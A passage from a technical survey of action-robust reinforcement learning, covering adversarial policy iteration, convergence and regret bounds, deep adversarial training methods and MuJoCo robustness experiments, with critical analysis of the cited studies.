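| 1 | Ledge, then forward | 10 | 8 | Ledge | 10 |
| 2 | Path, then sideways | 4 | 7.2 | Path | 7.2 |
| 3 | Ledge, then sideways | 4 | 7.2 | Path | 6.88 |

After round 1 the adversary steers towards the path, because the path was worth less than the ledge under the old values. It corrects this in the next round, and nothing changes after that. The adversary looks only one action ahead at each update, so a dangerous state takes several rounds to affect the value of the start state.

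The soft version of the algorithm moves the adversary only part of the way. With a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the new adversary policy is

$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k + \eta\,\bar\pi_{\text{greedy}},$$

where $\bar\pi_{\text{greedy}}$ is the policy from step 2. Tessler and colleagues arrive at this rule from gradient descent. A Frank–Wolfe update finds the allowed policy that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves a fraction $\eta$ towards it, and they prove that this policy is exactly $\bar\pi_{\text{greedy}}$. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives back the original algorithm.

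Let $v_k$ be the values in round $k$ and $v^*$ the values when both players act optimally. Tessler and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert v_k - v^* \rVert_\infty \;\le\; (1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert v_{k-1} - v^* \rVert_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest error in any state. The proof has three parts.

- The agent always plays its best response, so $v_k$ never falls below $v^*$.
- Let $T$ be the operation that replaces $v$ with the right-hand side of the PR-MDP's optimality equation. After a soft update, $v_{k+1} \le (1-\eta)\,v_k + \eta\, T v_k$.
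- Applying $T$ leaves $v^*$ unchanged and shrinks the distance to it by a factor of at least $\gamma$. The error therefore shrinks to at most $(1-\eta) + \eta\gamma$ times its old size.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error bound is multiplied each round by 0.9 for $\eta = 1$ and by 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$, so it halves in about 7 rounds and 69 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, halving takes about 69 and 693 rounds. Each round includes solving a whole MDP for the agent.

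The bound favours $\eta = 1$, so small steps need another justification. Tessler and colleagues expect the soft version to be less sensitive to errors in the computed values, but they leave the error analysis to future work. They also point out that a small change in the adversary can completely change the agent's policy, and with it the states that the agent visits. This happens in the ledge example. With $\eta = 0.1$, four updates raise the adversary's chance of stepping sideways to 34%, and the agent still takes the ledge. The fifth raises it to 41%, and the agent switches to the path.

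The theorem bounds the value of the current pair of policies, but the designer wants to know what return the agent's policy guarantees against every adversary. In the PR-MDP, the theorem's bound also implies a bound on this guaranteed return, because the agent's best response is also the best policy for the values $v_k$, whatever the adversary does in the current step. By a standard argument, if $v_k$ is within $e$ of $v^*$, the guaranteed return is within $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible, which is $18e$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

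### Why the NR-MDP is harder

In the PR-MDP, the adversary's update is a simple search, because its worst action does not depend on what the agent does in that step. In the NR-MDP it does, so the update has to solve a small game in every state, where $x = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$ is the executed blend:

$$\min_{\bar\pi}\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar a \sim \bar\pi}\Big[ r(s,x) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, x)\, v(s') \Big].$$

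If each player has 11 possible torques, the PR-MDP update compares 11 numbers, while the NR-MDP update solves a game with 121 payoffs, whose solution may be a randomised strategy.

The earlier one-step task with reward $|a + \bar a|/2$ shows what goes wrong without this game. If the adversary plays −1, the agent's best response is −1, which earns 1. The adversary then switches to 1, the agent follows, and they keep switching in this way forever. After each response by the agent, the pair appears to be worth 1, although the game's value is 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the adversary becomes a random mixture and the apparent value settles between 0.5 and 0.55. But the agent still switches between 1 and −1, and either action earns 0 against its worst adversary.

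Tessler and colleagues state that policy iteration with the full one-step game also converges in the NR-MDP, with a factor of $\gamma$. This result is again about values. Always playing 1 is still a best response to the optimal adversary, so the designer has to take the agent's policy from the one-step game as well to get the coin toss.

### Unknown dynamics and certificates

Policy iteration needs the transition dynamics. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) study how many episodes an agent needs if it has to learn the dynamics. They consider a PR-MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

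Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC) keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value of every action. It adds or subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the data accumulate. Before each run, it recomputes both estimates, working backwards from the last step. The agent then chooses the action with the highest optimistic value, but with probability $\alpha$ the algorithm, acting as the adversary, replaces it with the action that has the lowest pessimistic value. The adversary therefore concentrates on actions that might be disastrous, which the agent needs to know about.

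With high probability, the four quantities in this chain are in order:

$$\text{optimistic value} \;\ge\; \text{best guaranteed return} \;\ge\; \text{guaranteed return of the current policy} \;\ge\; \text{pessimistic value}.$$

If the outer two are 7.4 and 6.9 at the start state, the current policy earns at least 6.9 on average against any adversary of strength $\alpha$, and no other policy's guaranteed average can be more than 0.5 higher. The word "certificate" in the algorithm's name refers to these bounds.

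Liu, Liu and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, which adds up the shortfall from the best guaranteed return over all $K$ runs. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, they prove

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3, \qquad \text{runs for an error of } \epsilon \;\lesssim\; \frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon}.$$

After many runs, therefore, quadrupling their number halves the average regret. The leading terms match known lower bounds for ordinary MDPs. Since an ordinary MDP is a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0$, no algorithm that works for every $\alpha$ can do much better. This comparison doesn't rule out faster learning when $\alpha$ is large and the agent's choices matter less.

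General algorithms for two-player games need more runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues list one that needs $A$ times as many and another that needs $H^2$ times as many. A general game has a separate outcome for every pair of actions, while a PR-MDP has one outcome per executed action, and both players can learn from that outcome.

Even at the optimal rate, training requires far too many runs for a robot. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per run and an error of 0.1, each term of the bound is four million runs. The bound does not apply to a walker, because its states are continuous.

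### Two networks and one critic

For robots, Tessler and colleagues adapt deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Ordinary DDPG trains an actor network, which maps each state to an action, and a critic network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Action-robust DDPG adds a third network, the adversary, which also maps states to actions. The agent and adversary share one critic, which estimates the return under their joint behaviour.

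Write $\mu_\theta$ for the agent's network and $\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}$ for the adversary's, where $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ are their parameters. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Choose an action by the rule of the PR-MDP or the NR-MDP, execute it in the simulator, and store the result in a memory of past transitions.
2. Draw a batch from the memory and update the agent and the critic. Do this $N$ times.
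3. Draw another batch and update the adversary once.

The critic learns to predict the reward plus a discounted estimate of what follows. For the PR-MDP its target is

$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s', \mu_\theta(s')) + \alpha\, Q(s', \bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s'))\big],$$

and for the NR-MDP it is $r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', (1-\alpha)\mu_\theta(s') + \alpha\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s')\big)$. The agent follows its gradient uphill and the adversary follows its own downhill:

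$$\nabla_\theta J = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big], \qquad \nabla_{\bar\theta} J = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\bar\theta}\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big].$$

In the PR-MDP, each player evaluates the slope of $Q$ at its own action. In the NR-MDP, both players evaluate it at the blended action, so their updates move that action in opposite directions.

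The $N$ agent updates approximate the exact best response in policy iteration, and the single adversary update approximates the small step $\eta$. As a result, four guarantees no longer hold.

- The convergence theorem assumes exact values in finitely many states. Tessler and colleagues concede that with neural networks nothing ensures convergence, and that the method is then a heuristic.
- The theorem for the soft algorithm never covered the NR-MDP, although they use the same training scheme for it.
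- A deterministic network can miss the best policy in an NR-MDP, as in the coin-toss task.
- Gradient descent may leave the adversary at an action that is only locally the worst.

The equivalence theorem still holds for any trained policy, but it concerns the worst-case adversary. Training may not find that adversary, so the policy's return against the trained adversary is only an upper bound on its worst-case return.

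### When alternating updates become unstable

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, the 2017 method in which the adversary applies forces, also trains the two players in turn. Zhang, Hu and Başar examined such schemes in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using the simplest case from control theory, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They observed that greedy alternation can easily destabilise the system.

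An example with numbers chosen for illustration shows how. The state follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, where the agent applies $u = -kx$ and the adversary applies $w = lx$. The agent's loss at each step is $x^2 + u^2 - 3w^2$. The last term penalises the adversary for the size of its disturbance, much as Morimoto and Doya's bonus does.

While the adversary is inactive, the agent's best controller is $k \approx 0.62$, which shrinks the state by 62% at each step. If the adversary then trains to completion, it can cancel this controller exactly by choosing $l \approx 0.62$, so that the state never shrinks. Each step then adds $1.38x^2$ to the agent's cost, while the adversary's penalty is only $1.15x^2$, so the total grows without limit. With a slightly larger $l$, the state itself grows.

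Yet this game has a saddle point, at $k \approx 0.82$ and $l \approx 0.27$, where the state shrinks by more than half at each step. Without an adversary, any $k$ between 0 and 2 keeps the system stable. Training can go wrong on the way to the saddle point because only a $k$ between about 0.71 and 1.13 keeps the adversary's maximum damage finite, and an agent that adapts to a weak adversary leaves that range. Smaller steps do not necessarily help, because an agent that starts at $k = 0.9$ and gradually adapts to an inactive adversary still crosses 0.71 as it moves towards 0.62.

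Zhang, Hu and Başar propose other algorithms and analyse their convergence. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper describes a double loop of policy gradients that keeps the controller robustly stabilising throughout training. In the example, $k$ therefore stays between 0.71 and 1.13. The reviewer also objects that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice.

Probabilistic robust policy iteration also alternates greedily, and it converges. Its rewards are bounded and discounted, so no adversary can make the agent's loss infinite. However, a walker trained with bounded rewards can still spend its training lying on the floor. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) argues that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller, and that an adversary that is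 too strong biases the data and may even make the final policy less robust. The paper therefore adds a constraint from the control theory of dissipation, which limits how fast a disturbance can add to a system's stored energy.

Linear systems also allow some positive results. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies global convergence in a linear-quadratic case, using another equivalence between an average and a worst case. A risk-sensitive agent optimises the average of an exponential function of its return, which gives bad runs extra weight. The equilibrium of a game against a hypothetical adversary gives this agent's optimal policy.

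### Adding noise to the updates

Gradient training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. The agent picks a number $\theta$ to maximise $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$, and the adversary picks $\omega$ to minimise it. The saddle point is (0, 0), with value 0, but both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$, where the agent gets −0.25.

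If training starts at (1, 1), it moves along a circle to about (1.37, 0.37) and stops. The agent could bring the objective back to 0 by choosing $\theta = 0$, but its gradient is zero, so it stays where it is. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that training in continuous time always ends on the bad curve if it starts with $\theta\omega > 0.5$. Newton's method, which uses the exact curvature, does not help either because it keeps $\theta\omega$ constant.

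They add that training converges to the saddle point from other starting points. The continuous equations do not support this, because they keep $\theta^2 + \omega^2$ constant, so a pair that starts near the saddle point circles it for ever. The pair can spiral inwards only under a method that takes finite steps, such as the extra-gradient method.

Their alternative is to look for a mixed equilibrium, which is a pair of probability distributions, $p$ over the agent's parameters and $q$ over the adversary's:

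$$\max_p\ \min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\omega)\big].$$

For a fixed $q$, this is domain randomisation over adversary policies, and minimising over $q$ looks for the least favourable distribution.

To sample from such distributions, Kamalaruban and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. The agent's update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

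where $\eta$ is now the learning rate, $\xi$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The adversary's update has the same form with the sign of the gradient reversed. Each player takes several noisy steps, keeps a running average of its parameters, and then moves towards that average.

The noise can move the players off the bad curve. The proof shows only that, for a pair that starts on the curve, the expected value of $\theta\omega$ is lower two updates later. It does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. At the point (1.37, 0.37) with a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a decrease of about 0.000009.

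The algorithm also returns a single pair of networks instead of the two distributions. In the coin-toss task, averaging an agent that plays 1 with one that plays −1 can produce an agent that plays 0, which guarantees nothing. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that their training is more stable, and explicitly leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses Langevin updates for both players in an action-robust method for drones, and scales the noise separately for each parameter.

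### Removing the adversary network

A critic already contains much of what an adversary needs to know. With a handful of actions, the designer can skip the adversary network and simply look up the action with the lowest $Q$. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, extend this idea to continuous actions. Their adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, no component of which may exceed $\epsilon$ in size. They train a critic $Q_{\text{adv}}$ towards the target

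$$r + \gamma \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\big].$$

The minimum covers only one step, but $Q_{\text{adv}}$ on the right accounts for perturbations at all later steps. Nie and colleagues prove that repeating this update for a fixed policy converges to the policy's return against its worst adversary. They then improve the policy by maximising the worst perturbed value in each state, and prove that this return never falls and that the policy converges to the optimal one.

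This avoids training a second policy, but choosing a policy to maximise the worst perturbed value is still the one-step game that makes the NR-MDP hard. Nie and colleagues approximate the worst perturbation by projected gradient descent, which takes several downhill steps in $\delta$ and returns $\delta$ to the permitted range after each. If the search misses the true minimum, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is too high and the policy looks safer than it is.

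Their practical algorithms also pursue a different goal from the one in the theorems. In the version with a deterministic policy $\mu$, an ordinary critic $Q$ estimates the return without perturbations, and the policy maximises

$$\omega\, Q(s, \mu(s)) + (1-\omega)\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \mu(s)+\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the approximate worst perturbation and $\omega$ is a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, tuned for each task. When the gradients of the two terms point in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other. The convergence theorem covers $\omega = 0$ with exact minimisation, so it does not apply to a policy trained with $\omega = 0.5$.

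During training, this deterministic version executes the agent's own actions with some exploration noise and uses the perturbations only in the critic's calculations. That would be an advantage on a real machine, where deliberately bad actions can break something. However, the agent may rarely visit the states into which an adversary would push it, and the critic's estimates of their values would then rest on little data.

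### Choosing the adversary's strength

Every method so far takes $\alpha$, or the limit $\epsilon$, as given. Viano and colleagues related $\alpha$ to an estimated distance between two sets of dynamics, but such an estimate is rarely available for a robot. Most researchers try several values and keep the best.

Tessler and colleagues tried $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and $N$ from 2 to 20 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and scored each setting on body masses not used in training. The PR-MDP did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, and they chose 0.1 with ten agent updates per adversary update. The NR-MDP showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could alter the results drastically. They again chose 0.1, but with one agent update per adversary update, and used both settings on other robots.

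This search somewhat weakens the argument that the designer needs to supply only $\alpha$, because its scoring used a range of masses. A designer who knows that range could also have randomised over it.

Nie and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.3 for each task. On a simulated walker with test perturbations of up to 0.2, training with $\epsilon$ between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the most robust policies. Matching $\epsilon$ to the expected disturbance is therefore a reasonable starting point when the disturbance acts on the actions. This rule can't be used to set $\epsilon$ for a heavier torso, because the equivalent torque changes with every command.

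Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adjust $\alpha$ during training instead. In their tests of the NR-MDP, the return without any model mismatch tended to fall as $\alpha$ rose towards 0.2, though not steadily, so no single value was obviously right. Their method, Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (A2P), starts at $\alpha = 0.1$ and measures the distance $d$ between the agent's action and the adversary's. It compares $d$ with a moving average $\bar d$ of earlier distances and sets

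$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d - d)\;\sigma\big(|\bar d - d|\big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $\sigma$ is presumably the logistic function. When the two actions are closer than usual, $\alpha$ rises, and when they are further apart, it falls. In an NR-MDP the executed action differs from the agent's by $\alpha$ times the distance, so the rule tends to even out the size of the disturbance. Liu, Kuang and Wang explain it the other way round, and write that a nearby adversarial action should weaken the attack.

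The rule uses neither the agent's return nor any test of robustness, although the paper describes it as responding to relative performance. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, its value here is never below 0.5, so $\alpha$ changes by at least $c/2$ at every update and does not converge.

Liu, Kuang and Wang prove that the values converge for a fixed policy and any fixed $\alpha$, and that each exact update improves the policy. Neither result covers an $\alpha$ that keeps changing. Since $\alpha$ defines the family of environments, that family changes as A2P trains the agent, and the designer can't say in advance which family the final policy is meant to handle.

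## Simulation experiments with a single adversary

The proofs do not guarantee robustness to permanent changes in a robot's mass or friction. In a deterministic simulator, such a change lies outside the PR-MDP family for every α below 1, and an NR-MDP adversary can imitate only some of these changes. Only experiments can show whether training against an adversary still helps when mass or friction changes.

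In most of these experiments, researchers train one agent alone in the nominal environment and another against an adversary. They then remove the adversary, change the simulated robot's mass or friction, and compare the two agents' returns. The robots are usually standard MuJoCo models. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, and InvertedPendulum is a pole on a cart.

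### Pushing the robot from outside

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* followed this plan in 2017. Its adversary pushes the robot at points that the researchers chose by hand.

| Robot | Motors | Where the adversary pushes | Force components |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1 | Centre of the pole | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | 2 | Centre of the body | 3 |
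| Hopper | 3 | Foot | 2 |
| Walker | 6 | Both feet | 4 |

Some of these forces have effects that the motors can't produce. For example, a push on Hopper's foot can change the path of its centre of mass in mid-air. So this adversary is not an action adversary in the sense of the PR-MDP or the NR-MDP, though each fixed version of it still turns the simulator into a different environment.

Pinto and colleagues trained the two players in turn, with 50 random seeds per task, and compared the results with ordinary training by the same algorithm. On four of the five robots, the policies trained against an adversary had a higher average return and lower variance, even when tested with unchanged physics and no adversary. On InvertedPendulum, an easy task, the two methods did about equally well.

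They then varied the torso's mass around its training value, which was 3.53 for Hopper and Walker, and separately varied the friction. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. The policies trained against the adversary were more robust to both changes. When mass and friction changed together, these policies also had higher returns in most combinations.

The learned adversary's behaviour in Hopper suggests a reason for the friction result. The adversary pushed the robot backwards when it was in the air and pulled up on its foot when the foot was on the ground. A foot's maximum grip is proportional to the force pressing it to the ground. If that force is 40 newtons and the adversary pulls up with 10, the grip falls by a quarter, as it would if the friction coefficient fell by a quarter. The agent therefore trained in conditions similar to a slippery floor, even though the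 friction coefficient never changed.

The same reasoning does not explain the mass result, because Hopper's adversary cannot imitate a heavier torso while Hopper is standing. A heavier torso puts more load on the leg, but when the adversary pushes down on a planted foot, it only presses the foot harder against the floor. The robustness to mass may have come from a generally more stable gait.

A policy can earn higher returns at every mass without being more robust to changes in mass. If one policy returns 3,000 at the normal mass and 2,000 at a changed mass, while another returns 2,500 and 1,500, the first is better at both masses, but both lose 1,000. This matters here because the policies trained against an adversary already earned higher returns at the normal mass. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on Walker produce a stable gait. A method can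 therefore raise the average simply by failing less often.

### Interfering with the agent's own actions

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues tested adversaries that could act only through the agent's own motors. Their search for good settings on Hopper, described earlier, also covered three exploration schemes: no noise, noise in the actions, and noise in the network's parameters. They trained each configuration with five seeds, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, on body masses not used in training. They compared the results with ordinary DDPG, using the exploration noise that worked best for it.

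In the search, α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for the PR-MDP, and there was no clear pattern for the NR-MDP. Tessler and colleagues used α = 0.1 for both on the other robots. Those robots are a fairer test than Hopper, where the researchers picked the settings that scored well on unseen masses, so good scores there are partly a result of the selection. On most of the other robots, the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP both still beat ordinary DDPG, and neither was consistently better than the other.

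The tests included two kinds of disturbance, random actions and changed mass. For random actions, the simulator replaced the agent's action with a random one, with a probability that varied from test to test. A PR-MDP adversary with α = 0.1 can produce any such disturbance up to a probability of 0.1, by sometimes playing a random action and otherwise copying the agent. The agent's worst-case training therefore already covers random actions up to that level. Changed mass is the more informative test because it alters the physics, and the PR-MDP's guarantee doesn't extend to it.

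The PR-MDP did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit a different task, and that an adversary that is too strong can prevent the agent from learning to balance the pole. With α = 0.1, the adversary takes over for three steps in a row about once in every 1,000 steps, and it can push the cart the wrong way each time. A walking robot may have time to recover from this, but the agent cannot recover once the pole has tipped too far.

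### Why the return rose without any disturbance

Both studies found that training against an adversary often improved the return in the unchanged nominal environment. Tessler and colleagues call this surprising, and the theory makes it seem more so. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest nominal return, which no robust policy can exceed. If a robust method does better in the nominal environment, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy. The improvement is therefore evidence about how well the algorithms learn, but it provides little evidence about families of environments.

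One likely cause is exploration. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never find a better gait, which is why DDPG normally adds noise to its actions or its network's parameters. The PR-MDP agent outperformed the DDPG baseline even without this noise, so the adversary's interference seems to have provided enough exploration by itself.

Tessler and colleagues also let the agent act alone during training, while the adversary still influenced the network updates. If the improvement came only from exploration, it should have disappeared. Most of it remained in the NR-MDP, where letting the adversary act too added only a little stability. In the PR-MDP, the improvement required both the modified updates and the adversary's actions.

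The difference may arise from what the critic has to estimate. If torques range from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1, the NR-MDP's blended action differs from the agent's own by at most 0.2, and ordinary exploration noise gives the critic some data on actions that close. In the PR-MDP, the critic has to estimate the value of the adversary's action itself, which may lie at the opposite end of the range, and this estimate is a guess if that action is never executed.

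The deterministic version of Nie and colleagues' method also keeps perturbations out of the simulator and uses them only in the critic's calculations. Their perturbations are small, like those of the NR-MDP, so the 2019 experiment gives some reason to expect the approach to work, though less reason to expect it to work with an adversary that makes rare but large changes.

A second experiment reversed the training schedule, so that the adversary received several updates for each agent update. Tessler and colleagues expected the reversal not to matter, because the max-min and min-max returns are equal in the PR-MDP, but the stronger adversary lowered performance.

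The theorem equates two optimal values but doesn't cover how fast different training schedules reach them, so it does not really predict the outcome of this experiment. Tessler and colleagues trained for the same number of steps in both cases, so the agent had fewer updates under the reversed schedule. Reversing a 10:1 ratio, for example, would leave the agent with a tenth as many. They also suggest that a better-trained adversary may push the agent more quickly into a poor solution. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

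### Imitating an expert in the wrong simulator

Viano and colleagues (2022) tested an action adversary in imitation learning, where the learner copies an expert while training in a simulator with different physics. They say they chose action-robustness over domain randomisation because it needs only one simulator and because the equivalence between the two approaches is "already established", citing Tessler and colleagues.

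The first reason is sound, but the second overstates the theorem, which does not cover average performance over different masses or friction coefficients. The experiments by Viano and colleagues are therefore a useful test of what happens when researchers rely on the overstated version.

The robust method adds a PR-MDP adversary to an existing imitation method. In the existing method, a classifier learns to tell the expert's movements apart from the learner's, and the learner receives more reward when its movements look like the expert's.

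The researchers used the default MuJoCo settings to represent the real world. In the training simulator, they multiplied either the robot's mass or its joint friction by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2. The learner received ten recordings of the expert's states and trained for about three million steps, with three seeds per setting. The researchers measured its return in the default environment, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

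The paper reports that the robust method transferred better than plain imitation, given a suitable α. The experiments covered seven adversary strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The table lists the best strength for each mismatch, converted to the adversary's share. An asterisk means that plain imitation did better than the robust method at all seven strengths.

| Robot and altered quantity | ×0.5 | ×0.75 | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×2 |
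|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Walker, friction | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.10* | 0.01* | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah, mass | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Walker, mass | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Hopper, mass | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Double pendulum, mass | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
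| Swimmer, mass | 0.04* | 0.001* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Plain imitation won only 4 of the 40 comparisons, but each comparison set one plain version against the best of seven robust ones. If the adversary made no difference and the eight versions ranked randomly, plain imitation would still win only about 5 of the 40. The count is therefore no evidence for the method, and the evidence has to come from the size of the improvements.

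In the ×1 column, the simulator and the "real" environment are identical, yet in every row at least one adversary beat plain imitation. If adversaries helped only by standing in for wrong physics, we would expect plain imitation to win here. As in the earlier studies, at least part of the benefit may come from better learning, or from picking the best of several runs.

Chance affects the choice of α. For HalfCheetah, the ×1 entries for friction and mass describe the same environment, but the best α is 0.001 in one row and 0.02 in the other. With three seeds per setting, random variation between runs can easily produce a twentyfold difference.

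The best α also doesn't grow with the mismatch. For Hopper it falls steadily as the simulated mass increases, from 0.10 at half the real mass to 0.001 at twice the real mass. This may be because an adversary that opposes the agent's pushes has a similar effect to extra weight, which helps the agent prepare for a real robot that is heavier than the simulated one, but not for one that is lighter. But none of the other robots shows the same trend.

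Even in the favourable direction, the adversaries were far too weak to reproduce the mismatch. For the block in the earlier mechanical example, reversing 10% of full-strength pushes has about the same average effect as raising the mass by a quarter. A share of 0.04 corresponds to an increase of only about 9%, whereas the real robot here was up to twice as heavy as the simulated one. If the adversary improved transfer over this gap, the improvement cannot have come from training on an equivalent environment.

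### Choosing the strength with limited access

Viano and colleagues needed access to the deployment environment to choose α. They ran the trained policies there once for each value of α and kept the value with the highest return. They describe this as minimal access, and it requires much less interaction with that environment than training there from scratch.

It would still be a lot of work on a physical robot. Each evaluation lasted up to 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at 100 actions per second. Testing eight settings with three seeds each would take nearly seven hours for a single mismatch, and some of those policies would presumably make the robot fall over repeatedly. A designer who already has a rough idea of α could test fewer values. Viano and colleagues also suggest running a safe policy in both environments and using the recorded states to estimate how much the dynamics differ.

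Choosing and reporting the best result from the same runs can make a method look better than it is. Viano and colleagues checked for this bias in a smaller task by training again with new seeds after they had chosen α, and found no sign of it. They do not report such a check for the MuJoCo robots, where the choice of α for HalfCheetah was very unstable.

In this smaller task, a point has to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one without going near the middle. With probability $\epsilon$, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves the point towards the middle. The expert and the learner have different values of $\epsilon$, from 0 to 0.1 for the expert and from 0 to 0.2 for the learner. The robust method often imitated the expert much better than plain imitation did, again with a suitable α.

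An action adversary cannot quite reproduce this mismatch, although it resembles a PR-MDP in that something replaces the agent's action at random. The unwanted step has length 0.1, while the adversary is limited to the agent's own steps, which are at most about 0.07 long. When the learner's $\epsilon$ is higher than the expert's, the adversary would also have to remove interference already in the simulator, but it can only add more. The deployment environment therefore usually lies outside the family, even in an example this close to the theorem.

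### When a fixed adversary lowers the return

The improvement in nominal return did not always appear in later work. In 2024, Liu, Kuang and Wang added an NR-MDP adversary to soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that already rewards the agent for varying its actions. With a fixed α, the adversary lowered the return during training. In a preliminary comparison on three tasks, α = 0.2 clearly reduced the nominal return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while α = 0.01 left it about the same.

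This fits the explanation that the adversary in the 2019 study partly made up for poor exploration. An algorithm that explores well by itself has less to gain from interference, which may only hurt its performance. It also agrees with Eysenbach and Levine's finding that a large entropy bonus alone did about as well as the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP when the robot's mass changed. The studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

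In the same preliminary comparison, Liu, Kuang and Wang found that policies trained against the stronger adversary kept a larger share of their normal-mass return on most tasks when the mass changed. This measure can mislead. A policy that falls from 3,000 to 1,500 keeps half its return, while one that falls from 2,000 to 1,400 keeps 70%. The second looks more robust, although its return is lower in both environments.

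Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing returns directly. They trained ordinary SAC, SAC with a fixed adversary, and their A2P method, which adjusts α during training. They used five seeds and a million steps on each of four robots: Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and a humanoid. They then tested every method on each robot with 121 combinations of mass and friction, averaging 160 results for each combination.

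A2P had the best overall results on all four robots, with the largest advantage on Hopper and Walker. Its returns during training also stayed close to those of ordinary SAC on most tasks. This experiment is the broadest test of changed physics in this section. However, the researchers had used Hopper to choose the starting value of α, so the Hopper result is again the least independent.

A further comparison tested whether the rule for adjusting α matters. In one version α followed the rule, and in the other it took random values from a suitable range. The rule produced more robust policies. Both versions had a learned adversary, so this comparison doesn't show whether random disturbances could have replaced the adversary.

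### Disturbances of a different kind

A policy that is robust to one adversary may not be robust to another. Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary specifically against it. The policies that had trained with an adversary did better than those that had not. Pinto and colleagues attributed this to training on similar adversaries, so the test is evidence of robustness to that kind of force but not to other kinds.

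Nie and colleagues report that their 2025 method improves robustness to several kinds of action perturbation while maintaining nominal performance. This is good evidence that the method would help a robot with unreliable motors, but weaker evidence that it would help one with a heavier torso or worn feet, for the mechanical reasons given earlier.

Liu, Kuang and Wang tried a different type of disturbance on Hopper, perturbing the agent's observations. They tested several values of a parameter $\beta$, which sets how slowly A2P's moving average of distances changes. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for three of these values.

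| $\beta$ | Return without attack | Return with perturbed observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,678 ± 857 | 1,590 ± 239 |
| 0.5 | 3,043 ± 477 | 2,621 ± 806 |
| 1 | 2,972 ± 537 | 2,566 ± 791 |

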